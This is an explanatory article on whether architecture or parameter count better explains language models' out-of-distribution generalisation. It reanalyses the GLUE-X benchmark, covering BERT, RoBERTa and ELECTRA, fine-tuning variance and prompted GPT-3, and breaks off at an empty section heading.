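# Model architecture versus parameter count in the out-of-distribution generalisation of language models

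## What the question means and how generalisation is measured

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to do well on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. Language models usually lose accuracy on such inputs, some much more than others. The difference could come from architecture, meaning the structure of the network's computation, or from size, measured by the number of parameters. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of shifted classification tasks, reported that the type of model mattered more than its parameter count. Testing that claim requires care because "type of model" usually covers several things at once, and because two reasonable ways of scoring generalisation can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

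### Language models, training and adaptation

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*, chapter *Large Language Models*). The literature also calls models such as BERT language models, although they fill in gaps in the middle of a sentence rather than predicting the next word. The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program called a tokenizer cuts text into them.

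A language model computes these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts to improve the predictions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared about 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters.

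Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, using a prediction task that needs no human labels. These pretraining objectives include predicting the next word and filling in masked words. Adaptation then gets the pretrained model to do a particular job, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the job and changes the model's weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, but the prompt contains only the instruction or question.

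### What counts as a shift

For decades the standard test of generalisation was to split a dataset at random, train a model on most of it and test it on the rest. Such test data are in-distribution (ID), since they come from the same source as the training data and were collected in the same way. Models became very good at these tests. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). Meanwhile, other studies kept finding that models with excellent scores on random splits failed on data from other sources.

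The formal version is short. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct output, and split their joint probability into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, or the task itself, $p(y \mid x)$, differs from that in the training data. Most studies aim to change only $p(x)$, but changing the inputs can also change the task. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but a compliment in a mascara review.

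The most familiar shift is a change of domain, such as fine-tuning a model on film reviews and then testing it on product reviews, which is one of the shifts in GLUE-X. Domains have no precise boundaries. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats even two sets of film reviews as different genres when one contains reviews by experts and the other contains longer reviews by ordinary viewers.

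Shifts in length are easier to control. The training sequences might have up to 40 symbols and the test sequences 100, with the same rule giving the right answer for both. Shifts in composition combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model might be trained on "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", then tested on "jump twice".

Testing a model on new items for a known benchmark is an unusual case, because the new items are meant to match the old ones. Suppose a public benchmark holds a thousand school arithmetic problems and somebody writes a thousand more, aiming for the same style and difficulty. The old problems have been on the web for years, so a model's training data may include them or near copies of them, which is called contamination. If the model scores higher on the old problems than on the new ones, and the new ones are no harder, the difference is benchmark overfitting. The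 test therefore measures how far the old score overstated the model's ability, not how well the model copes with unfamiliar material.

### Undisclosed training text

All these definitions compare test data with training data, but outsiders cannot see the training data of most large models. Fine-tuning partly solves this problem, because the experimenter knows the fine-tuning set and can define ID and OOD relative to it. Product reviews are then OOD for a model fine-tuned on film reviews, even though the pretraining text may well contain many product reviews. A prompted model has no fine-tuning set, so there is much less basis for calling test data ID or OOD. Yang and colleagues concede that, for this reason, how to define OOD generalisation for systems like ChatGPT is an open question. Researchers usually assume, without checking, that the test data differ from the training data, a practice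 Hupkes and colleagues call "assumed shift".

Disclosure has not improved much. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen developers and found that training data is still opaque. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic model information, which includes size and architecture, so neither of the two variables in the question is public for their models.

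Open data would only partly settle the matter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. The search covered all of the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. No single standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models on reworded duplicates of half the items in a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at a realistic rate, and accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Gains of this sort mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks.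 A test item can therefore be a poor test of generalisation even if neither it nor a paraphrase of it appears in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally, in its discussion of foundation models, that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

Flaws shared between datasets cause a related problem. Question-answering models often rely on shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase that appears near words from the question. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models by how little they relied on such shortcuts, then compared this ranking with the models' rankings on several test sets. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the ordinary ID test, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two popular OOD sets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. This is partly because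 the same shortcuts work in both the training set and the OOD sets.

To be certain of a distribution shift, researchers need to control the training text from the start. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch, character by character, on synthetic children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then testing it on stories with typos added. The drawback of this approach is that it uses only a toy model.

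### What changes along with the architecture

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets each token's representation draw on those of other tokens. In an encoder-only transformer, such as BERT, each token can draw on the text on both sides of it, which suits classification. In a decoder-only transformer, such as the GPT models, each token can draw only on the text before it, so the model can generate text one token at a time. An encoder-decoder transformer, such as T5, combines an encoder, which processes the input, with a decoder, which produces the output while drawing on the encoder's result.

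Recurrent networks are older and can work without attention. They process text in order and update a fixed-size internal state with each token. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state forward, but their update rule allows efficient training on all positions of a long text at once.

Models with these different structures usually differ in other ways too. Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models* points out that architecture influences the type of pretraining, since predicting masked words suits an encoder and predicting the next word suits a decoder. Developers also choose their own pretraining text, tokenizer and length of training. A difference between model families, meaning the models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes, may therefore have causes other than architecture. For example, RoBERTa has the same stack of layers as BERT, but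 its developers used much more text, longer training, a different tokenizer and a simpler objective. If RoBERTa beats BERT on shifted data, the improvement comes from those changes rather than from the architecture.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of model size. Yang and colleagues list BERT-large at 335 million parameters and RoBERTa-large at 355 million, although the two models' layers are identical in shape. The extra 20 million come from RoBERTa's larger vocabulary, since every entry needs its own row of weights.

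Parameter count, depth and computation can also vary separately. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ (the number of values that represent each token) has about $12d^2$ weights, so a stack of $L$ layers has about $12Ld^2$, not counting the vocabulary table. Twelve layers of width 1,024 have roughly 151 million weights, and so do three layers of width 2,048. If all twelve layers of width 1,024 share one set of weights, the count falls to about 12.6 million, while the computation per token stays the same. ALBERT shares weights in this way. Its base version has the same number of layers as BERT-base but 12 million parameters instead of 109 million, although a more compact vocabulary table accounts for some of the reduction.

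### Three ways of keeping score

The simplest measure is the OOD score, which is accuracy, or whatever metric the task uses, on the shifted data. This is the number that matters when choosing a model for such data. But it does not separate generalisation from overall ability, because a model that is better at everything will also score higher.

Relative drop asks how much of the ID score survives:

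$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{ID} - \text{OOD}}{\text{ID}}$$

Yang and colleagues call this measure the "decreased ratio". A model that guesses at random on a two-way task scores about 50 on both sets, so its relative drop is about zero, which this measure counts as perfect generalisation. Also, if the shifted test is harder, every model's score drops even if the material is no less familiar.

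Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a third measure, effective robustness. They noticed that among ordinary image classifiers the ID score predicts the OOD score very closely, so they counted only what lies above the prediction:

$$\rho = \text{OOD} - \beta(\text{ID})$$

Here $\beta$ is a trend fitted to the logit-transformed scores of a set of baseline models, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a gain from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for more than a gain from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best linear fit. To obtain $\beta$ for a given model, one takes the logit of its ID score, applies the line's slope $a$ and intercept $b$, and converts the result back to an ordinary score.

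In a hypothetical example, Model A scores 90 ID and 75 OOD, and Model B scores 80 ID and 70 OOD. The example uses two possible baselines for effective robustness, a steep one ($a = 0.8$, $b = -0.4$) and a flat one ($a = 0.2$, $b = 0.55$).

| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score | 75 | 70 | A |
| Relative drop | 16.7% | 12.5% | B |
| Effective robustness, steep baseline | −4.5 | +3.0 | B |
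| Effective robustness, flat baseline | +2.1 | +0.4 | A |

Model A's ID score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20. The steep baseline maps this to 1.36, which converts back to an expected OOD score of 79.5. Model A scores 4.5 points below that, while Model B scores 3 points above its expected 67.0. Under the flat baseline, the expected OOD score for a model with a high ID score is much lower, and Model A comes out ahead. A model's effective robustness is therefore defined only relative to a particular set of other models and a particular shift. The flat case does occur, since Awadalla and colleagues found flatter trends on SearchQA than on their other datasets.

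A good value of $\rho$ is not enough by itself either. Taori and colleagues tested image models trained to withstand small adversarial changes. On a test built from video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Yet those built on ResNet50, a common network, averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than ResNet50 without this training. They had lost so much ID accuracy that the baseline predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames.

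The same study shows that factors other than architecture and parameter count can affect generalisation. Across 204 image models, changing the architecture moved a model along the trend line and hardly ever off it. Only larger and more varied training data lifted models above the line on several natural shifts, and it did not always do so. Of two networks trained with the same collection of 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of +1.1 points on a re-collected test set and the other −0.23. The two differed in both architecture and training method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

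### The comparison that would answer the question

An experimenter can isolate the effect of architecture by pretraining several architectures on the same text, with the same tokenizer, objective and number of training tokens, then adapting them all in the same way and testing them on the same distribution shifts. They can isolate the effect of size by training one architecture at several sizes under the same conditions. If they train every architecture at every size, they can also test whether one architecture gains more from size than another.

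Some choices in comparing architectures have no neutral option. Two architectures with equal parameter counts may need very different amounts of computation, so the experimenter has to choose whether to match parameters or computation, or report both comparisons. Architectures also cannot always be trained on the same objective. An encoder whose tokens can draw on the following text has nothing to learn from predicting the next word, because it can already see that word. Settings such as the learning rate need separate tuning for each architecture, or the comparison favours whichever one the defaults suit.

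Each cell of the grid also needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. If two architectures differ by 2 points and reruns of one of them differ by 3, the experiment has not shown a difference between the architectures. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that their architectures did not share a pretraining corpus and that they ran each fine-tuned model only once, though when they checked one model with other seeds, they found no substantial difference in robustness on average.

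Whether architecture matters more than parameter count depends on how much each one varies. Tripling the parameter count may have little effect compared with replacing a recurrent network with a transformer, but increasing it a thousandfold may have a much larger effect than switching between two kinds of transformer. A claim that one matters more than the other therefore needs to state the range of architectures and parameter counts compared.

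Each model in a controlled comparison needs a full pretraining run, and Hupkes and colleagues note that the expense makes such retraining difficult for very large models. Controlled comparisons therefore tend to use small models, while comparisons that include large ones tend to use whatever their developers have released.

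## The GLUE-X benchmark: nineteen models on shifted classification tasks

For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues took nineteen pretrained models as their developers released them, fine-tuned them on the training data of GLUE, and tested them on data from other sources. The models date from 2018 to 2020 and the largest has 774 million parameters, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest. The published tables contain enough detail to test the claim about model type and size.

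### Tasks, test sets and scoring

The benchmark uses eight GLUE tasks. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in CoLA it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In MRPC and QQP, it decides whether two texts mean the same thing, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. In the inference tasks MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one text implies another. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

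Each task has between one and four OOD test sets with the same labels. A model fine-tuned on SST-2, for instance, has to classify reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. For the two paraphrase tasks, a model fine-tuned on MRPC's news sentences is tested on QQP's questions from the website Quora, and vice versa. GLUE-X lists 15 OOD test sets, the smallest with about 4,000 items and the largest with 4 million. The shifts range from mild, such as a change of genre within MNLI, to severe, such as HANS, a set of sentence pairs that other researchers built to make models that rely on shortcuts fail.

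Most of these datasets already existed, but Yang and colleagues made one, the Grammar Test for CoLA, from multiple-choice questions in a school English exam. They labelled a sentence acceptable if the blank was filled with the right option and unacceptable if it was filled with a wrong one.

A model's overall score is its average over the eight tasks. Most tasks use accuracy, but CoLA uses Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers, so CoLA scores look low beside the others. For each model and task, GLUE-X searched for good fine-tuning settings, kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best ID score and tested it on the OOD sets. The ID scores come from GLUE's validation sets. If those sets were also used to choose the checkpoint, the ID scores are slightly too high and the drops slightly too large, though this should affect all nineteen models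 similarly.

There is also a human baseline. Annotators received instructions and a few ID examples, then labelled 1,000 items from each OOD set.

### Results and the claim about model type

Every model did worse on the shifted data, with an average relative drop of 20.05%. ELECTRA-large had the best in-distribution score (89.18) and the best out-of-distribution score (74.62), but it was best on only four of the eight tasks.

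Humans averaged 80.14 on the OOD sets. They beat the best model on five tasks, and almost half of their overall lead over ELECTRA-large comes from CoLA, where they scored 58.98 and it scored 37.85. The human average is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 81.3 instead, the average of a second set of human scores printed beside the GPT-3 results. The two sets differ on RTE, MRPC and QQP, and according to a footnote, the human scores on those tasks were still being adjusted. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a later survey with the same first author, uses the lower figure. The best model trailed humans by 5 to 7 points, depending on which human average is used.

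Yang and colleagues wrote that "model types could be more influential than the parameter size", citing the relative drop as evidence. T5's drop is 16.98% at 738 million parameters, 18.47% at 223 million and 18.57% at 61 million, while RoBERTa's is 18.46% in the large version and 19.40% in the base version. They argued that models of different sizes from one family resemble each other more than models of similar size from different families do, and so suggested that better architectures and training methods could improve OOD generalisation.

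### Checking the claim against the full table

Six of the families each have a smaller model of 109 to 139 million parameters and a larger one of 334 to 406 million. These twelve models allow a fairer test than T5 and RoBERTa alone.

| Family | OOD score, smaller | OOD score, larger | Gain | Relative drop, smaller | Relative drop, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 67.78 | 74.62 | 6.84 | 21.11% | 16.33% |
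| RoBERTa | 68.73 | 71.62 | 2.89 | 19.40% | 18.46% |
| BART | 65.89 | 70.38 | 4.49 | 20.65% | 19.15% |
| XLNet | 64.57 | 69.69 | 5.12 | 21.50% | 19.67% |
| BERT | 64.10 | 65.80 | 1.70 | 21.91% | 20.97% |
| GPT-2 | 61.16 | 65.03 | 3.87 | 22.88% | 20.54% |

Among the larger models, OOD scores run from 65.03 for GPT2-medium to 74.62 for ELECTRA-large, a spread of 9.6 points at nearly constant size. Among the smaller models, the spread is 7.6 points. Roughly tripling the parameters within a family adds 4.2 points on average. In a standard analysis of variance, family accounts for 61% of the variation among the twelve OOD scores and size for 34%. The remaining 5% arises because some families gain more from size than others.

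That result holds for a threefold difference in size, but some families in the benchmark cover a much wider range. Size can matter as much as family if it varies enough. GPT-2 gains 5.3 points from its smallest version to its largest, which has six times as many parameters. T5 gains 7.4 points over a twelvefold increase. ELECTRA gains 9.6 points, as much as the whole spread between families among the larger models, over a 25-fold increase from 13 million parameters to 334 million.

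T5 is a poor example for GLUE-X's argument, because its result depends on the measure. From the small to the large version, T5's OOD score rises from 65.43 to 72.81, and its ID score rises by almost the same amount, from 80.35 to 87.70. Both versions lose 14.9 points on shifted data, so the relative drop barely changes. The larger model is still the better choice for classifying unfamiliar text, since it gets many more answers right.

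ELECTRA is a counterexample even on relative drop, the paper's own measure. Its drop is 20.17% in the small version, 21.11% in the base version and 16.33% in the large version. That range of 4.8 points is slightly wider than the 4.6-point range across all six families among the larger models. When the analysis of variance uses relative drop for the twelve models in the table, it attributes 47% of the variance to family and 38% to size, a much weaker lead for family.

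Comparing the models by effective robustness leads to a third answer. A straight line fitted to the nineteen pairs of average scores accounts for 93% of the variation in OOD score. An ordinary line is good enough here because the averages mix accuracies with correlations, so a logit transform would have no clear meaning. The models' OOD scores range from 1.7 points below the line, for ELECTRA-base, to 2.6 points above it, for T5-small. Most of the differences between families are therefore differences in general ability, which also show up on ordinary test data. This agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that the type of model often had no effect on effective robustness in question answering.

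All three T5 models lie above the line, which is true of no other family with several sizes. T5-small is especially strong when fine-tuned on MRPC, with an OOD score of 71.63 against 69.96 for ELECTRA-large, a model more than five times its size. The cause could be T5's encoder-decoder architecture or its pretraining, which included supervised tasks, unlike that of RoBERTa and GPT-2 (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*). GLUE-X includes no T5 model pretrained without those tasks, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

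A few individual models do show that a high parameter count guarantees little. GPT2-large has the most parameters of the nineteen and comes ninth on OOD score, behind RoBERTa-base, which has a sixth as many. ALBERT-base, with only 12 million parameters, scores 65.30, slightly ahead of both BERT-base and GPT2-medium. (Yang and colleagues write that it also beats BERT-large, but their own table puts BERT-large half a point ahead.)

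### Three models with one architecture

The more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues use "model types" and "architectures" interchangeably, even though three of the families do not differ mainly in the structure of their networks. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are all encoder-only transformers, and their large versions have the same number of layers, with the same shape.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) left BERT's layers unchanged in *RoBERTa* because they wanted to know how much of the progress since BERT came from training choices. They simplified the pretraining objective by dropping one of BERT's two tasks, which was to decide whether one passage followed another in the original text.

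ELECTRA (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) has a new pretraining objective. BERT is trained to fill in masked words, so it learns directly from only about 15% of the tokens. In ELECTRA, a small second network fills the gaps with plausible words, and the main model learns from every token by predicting whether it is the original or a replacement. After pretraining, only the main model is kept and fine-tuned. Clark and colleagues state that its architecture and most of its settings are the same as BERT's.

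| | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Width | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 335 million | 355 million | 334 million |
| Pretraining text | 16 GB (3.3 billion tokens) | 160 GB | 33 billion tokens |
| Pretraining objective | Missing words, next passage | Missing words | Replaced words |
| Training computation (operations) | $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
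| GLUE-X OOD score | 65.80 | 71.62 | 74.62 |
| Relative drop | 20.97% | 18.46% | 16.33% |

The scores of these three models span 8.8 of the 9.6 points between the best and worst of the larger models. The three have almost the same architecture and parameter count, so neither can explain that difference. They differ in training text, amount of training and objective.

The pattern is weaker among the smaller models. BERT-base, ELECTRA-base and RoBERTa-base span 4.6 points of that group's 7.6-point range, and RoBERTa scores higher than ELECTRA. This leaves more room for an effect of architecture, mainly because GPT-2 scores so low. But GPT-2 also had different pretraining text and a different objective, so its low score doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

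BERT-large and GPT2-medium differ in architecture but have almost the same OOD scores, 65.80 and 65.03. BERT-large is an encoder, while GPT2-medium is a decoder, which is usually at a disadvantage in classification because its tokens cannot draw on later words. The direction of attention may still have an effect, since a difference in pretraining could have cancelled it out. But the ranking provides very little evidence about architecture, because models with the same architecture can differ by almost 9 points and these two differ by less than 1.

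Experiments by the developers, Liu and colleagues, suggest which of their changes mattered. They added the changes one at a time and reported only ID scores, but on GLUE-X those predict OOD scores well. The original BERT-large scored 86.6 on MNLI. Their training procedure raised this to 89.0 with about the same amount of text, although the model processed roughly three times as many sequences. Using ten times as much text then raised the score to 89.3, and training five times as long raised it to 90.2. They concluded that their result "raises questions about the relative importance of model architecture and pretraining objective" compared with dataset size and training time.

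To isolate the effect of the training objective, Clark and colleagues trained their own BERT-large with the same settings and computation as an early version of ELECTRA-large. The original BERT-large averaged 84.0 on GLUE's validation sets, and the retrained one averaged 87.2. The early ELECTRA-large averaged 89.0, and more than four times as much training raised that to 89.5. At a fixed architecture and size, more data and a longer, improved training run added about 3 points, and the new objective added almost 2 more.

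Part of ELECTRA's advantage on GLUE-X is probably because its pretraining resembles one of the tests. Clark and colleagues noticed that ELECTRA was unusually good at CoLA, and suggested that spotting ungrammatical sentences is close to spotting replaced words, which ELECTRA is pretrained to do. The resemblance is even closer in the Grammar Test, whose unacceptable sentences contain a plausible wrong option from an exam question. ELECTRA-large scored 37.85 there, RoBERTa-large 25.90 and BERT-large 16.77. Without CoLA, ELECTRA-large still has the highest average, but its lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.7 over RoBERTa-large and from 8.8 to 7.1 over BERT-large. Most of the lead over BERT-large therefore has some other source.

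GLUE-X reports a similar pattern in a separate analysis, which measured how far the words that drove a model's sentiment predictions overlapped with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. The overlap score (F1, which combines precision and recall) ranged from 11.45 to 20.54 over the nineteen models. RoBERTa-large had the lowest score, BERT-large had 18.14 and ELECTRA-large had 20.23, so models with the same architecture again spanned nearly the whole range. The overlap score is weak evidence about generalisation itself, because RoBERTa-large ranked third on OOD score and had the second-highest overlap on an inference dataset.

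The benchmark does not cleanly isolate the effect of size either. Developers tend to train their larger models more, so some of ELECTRA's 9.6-point gain from small to large, which looks like the benchmark's best evidence for size, may come from extra training. From the batch sizes and training steps that Clark and colleagues list, ELECTRA-large processed about seven times as many sequences as even their longest-trained small model. BERT gained only 1.7 points from base to large. Liu and colleagues found that BERT was badly undertrained, so its large version may not have had enough training to make use of its extra parameters.

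### How much fine-tuning runs vary

Selecting one checkpoint by its ID score leaves another source of uncertainty. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

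The 100 models performed almost identically on MNLI, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which is also one of GLUE-X's two OOD test sets for RTE. Some HANS items test whether models assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on items where this assumption gives the wrong answer. On the simplest kind, where the subject and object are swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

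An ID score therefore cannot distinguish a good run from a bad one on this kind of test. Of two BERT-base models with the same pretraining and fine-tuning data, one could easily look far more robust than the other. The true variation may be larger still, since McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning and not the pretraining.

The effect on the GLUE-X average is much smaller. The items with the 50-point range make up one of six main categories in HANS, and HANS is one of two test sets for one of eight tasks. If all of these count equally, a 50-point swing in that category moves the overall score by about half a point. The other five categories were fairly stable. RTE may be less stable than MNLI because it has only 2,500 training examples, compared with MNLI's 393,000. Clark and colleagues warn that results on small GLUE tasks can change substantially with the random seed, so they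 report the median of ten fine-tuning runs.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 8.8-point gap between BERT-large and ELECTRA-large, which also differ on nearly every task. But it could well explain the order of the models in the middle of the table. BART-base, BERT-large, T5-small, ALBERT-base, ELECTRA-small and GPT2-medium all have OOD scores between 65.0 and 65.9, with parameter counts from 12 million to 355 million.

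### Later tests

Two later studies tested parts of the claim with better controls, although neither isolated architecture by pretraining different networks on the same text.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers of width 128 to 24 layers of width 1,024, each on different amounts of data. This let them compare the OOD scores of large and small models at the same ID score, which is the idea behind effective robustness. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given ID score on every task. But at equal ID scores, larger models were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. Size made almost no difference in natural language inference and question answering.

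One of their dataset pairs, SST-2 and IMDB, is also in GLUE-X. Larger models had lower effective robustness on this pair because, after fine-tuning on SST-2, they scored higher on SST-2 but no higher on IMDB. The authors attribute this to text length, since SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDB reviews run to paragraphs. GLUE-X averages each task's score over several test sets, which can hide a result like this.

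The same study also compared versions of RoBERTa-base with the same architecture and size, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. More pretraining text improved average effective robustness in inference and sentiment analysis, though not in question answering. This is direct evidence that pretraining data can change how well a model generalises, as the comparison of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA suggests.

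Gupta and colleagues extended the range of sizes by fine-tuning nineteen models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders. They averaged the results over three random seeds for each model. Some of the shifts in GLUE-X were too easy for the better models. Models fine-tuned on MNLI generalised well to MNLI's second set of genres and to SNLI, another inference dataset, which are two of the three OOD test sets that GLUE-X uses for MNLI. Paraphrase detection remained difficult, with large drops on almost all the splits they tried. Results on HANS were mixed. On its word-overlap items, the best result from a model with at least 85% ID accuracy was 98.9%, but on its other two groups of items the best results were only about 70%.

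The effect of size was also tested with simple checks of basic skills, such as handling negation or a swapped-in synonym. All nineteen models exceeded 89% accuracy on QQP's ordinary test data, but some scored close to 50% on these checks. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off within each family, and on several individual checks accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next larger one. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than T5 with 11 billion.

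Changing the fine-tuning data had a clearer effect in one case. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset. The model's in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, but its accuracy no longer dropped markedly on any part of HANS.

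## GPT-3 175B against much smaller models

The largest of the nineteen models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned has 774 million parameters. In an appendix, they also tested GPT-3, a name that usually refers to a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 averaged 64.98 on the OOD test sets, about the same as ELECTRA-small (13 million parameters, 65.06) and GPT2-medium (355 million parameters, 65.03). However, they fine-tuned the smaller models on each task and only prompted GPT-3, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

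The size of the model behind the GPT-3 scores is uncertain. It was text-davinci-003, a later member of the GPT-3 series that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The figure of 175 billion parameters is for the original GPT-3 of 2020. Yang and colleagues give no parameter count for text-davinci-003 or for gpt-3.5-turbo, which they also tested and call GPT-3.5.

### Ahead on most tasks, far behind on two

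For each task, the prompt contained one randomly chosen ID example per label, and the test used 1,000 items. The table compares GPT-3's OOD scores with those of the two small models and with the best score among the nineteen.

| Task | GPT-3 | ELECTRA-small | GPT2-medium | Best of the nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.33 | 89.40 | 91.42 | 94.67 |
| MNLI (inference) | 61.50 | 70.57 | 72.82 | 77.59 |
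| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 79.00 | 75.02 | 77.70 | 81.72 |
| RTE (inference) | 71.03 | 65.89 | 66.60 | 81.52 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 59.55 | 59.64 | 57.75 | 72.66 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 55.41 | 65.14 | 67.53 | 77.24 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 73.74 | 72.36 | 69.16 | 81.14 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 27.31 | 22.48 | 17.26 | 37.85 |
| Average | 64.98 | 65.06 | 65.03 | 74.62 |

GPT-3 beats GPT2-medium on six of the eight tasks but loses by 11 to 12 points on the other two, MNLI and QQP, and the gains and losses cancel out. On MNLI and QQP, GPT-3 scores below all nineteen fine-tuned models, while on CoLA only ELECTRA-large does better. Without MNLI and QQP, GPT-3 averages 67.2, compared with 64.1 for ELECTRA-small and 63.3 for GPT2-medium. It rises from sixteenth of twenty models to eighth, but still trails ELECTRA-large by 6.6 points.

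The small gap is also well within sampling error. With 1,000 items, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the eight-task average has a standard error of roughly half a point.

GPT-3 probably scores low on MNLI and QQP relative to the fine-tuned models because both datasets have very large training sets, with hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs each. A model fine-tuned on that much data can learn exactly what the annotators counted as an implication or a paraphrase, whereas GPT-3 had to infer it from two or three examples. On RTE, where the training set is far smaller, GPT-3 beats both small models. GPT-3 was also behind on MNLI and QQP before any distribution shift, with ID scores of 69.27 and 72.15, while the lowest scores among the fine-tuned models were 81.93 and 88.63.

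As a decoder, GPT-3 cannot draw on later words, which may contribute to its score of 55.41 on QQP's shifted data but can't be the main reason for it. The three GPT-2 models are also decoders, and after fine-tuning they scored between 64.79 and 70.16 on the same data, at least 9 points higher.

### Correcting the published comparison

Yang and colleagues report an average of 69.68 for ELECTRA-large in the table comparing it with GPT-3, but its eight scores in that table average 74.68. The main results give 74.62 because they list a slightly lower score on SST-2. The error affects their reading of the results, since they describe GPT-3.5's average of 66.90 as "slightly lower" than ELECTRA-large's when it is 7.8 points lower. GPT-3's average is 9.7 points lower.

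The table's last column also mixes two measures. The 11.51 for GPT-3 is a difference in points, from 76.49 ID to 64.98 OOD. The 21.87 for ELECTRA-large is a relative drop in per cent, calculated from the wrong average. Computed the same way for all three, the relative drop is 15.0% for GPT-3, 14.7% for GPT-3.5 and 16.3% for ELECTRA-large.

GPT-3 has a smaller relative drop than ELECTRA-large, which has the smallest of the nineteen fine-tuned models, so it is more robust than all of them on the paper's own measure. GPT-3 also leads on effective robustness. A straight line fitted to the nineteen models' average ID and OOD scores predicts an OOD score of about 58 for a model with GPT-3's ID score, and GPT-3 scores almost 7 points above that. The fine-tuned model furthest above the line, T5-small, exceeds it by 2.6 points. The estimate for GPT-3 is rough because its ID score is lower than any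 of those used to fit the line.

These favourable results are no better as evidence about size. Fine-tuning fits a model to one dataset, so its score can fall when the data change. GPT-3 was prompted rather than fine-tuned, and one would expect a smaller drop from a prompted model of any size.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the scores are for reference only, that a fair comparison with the fine-tuned models is impossible, and that GPT-3's training text may have included the test sets.

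### Prompting and fine-tuning the same models

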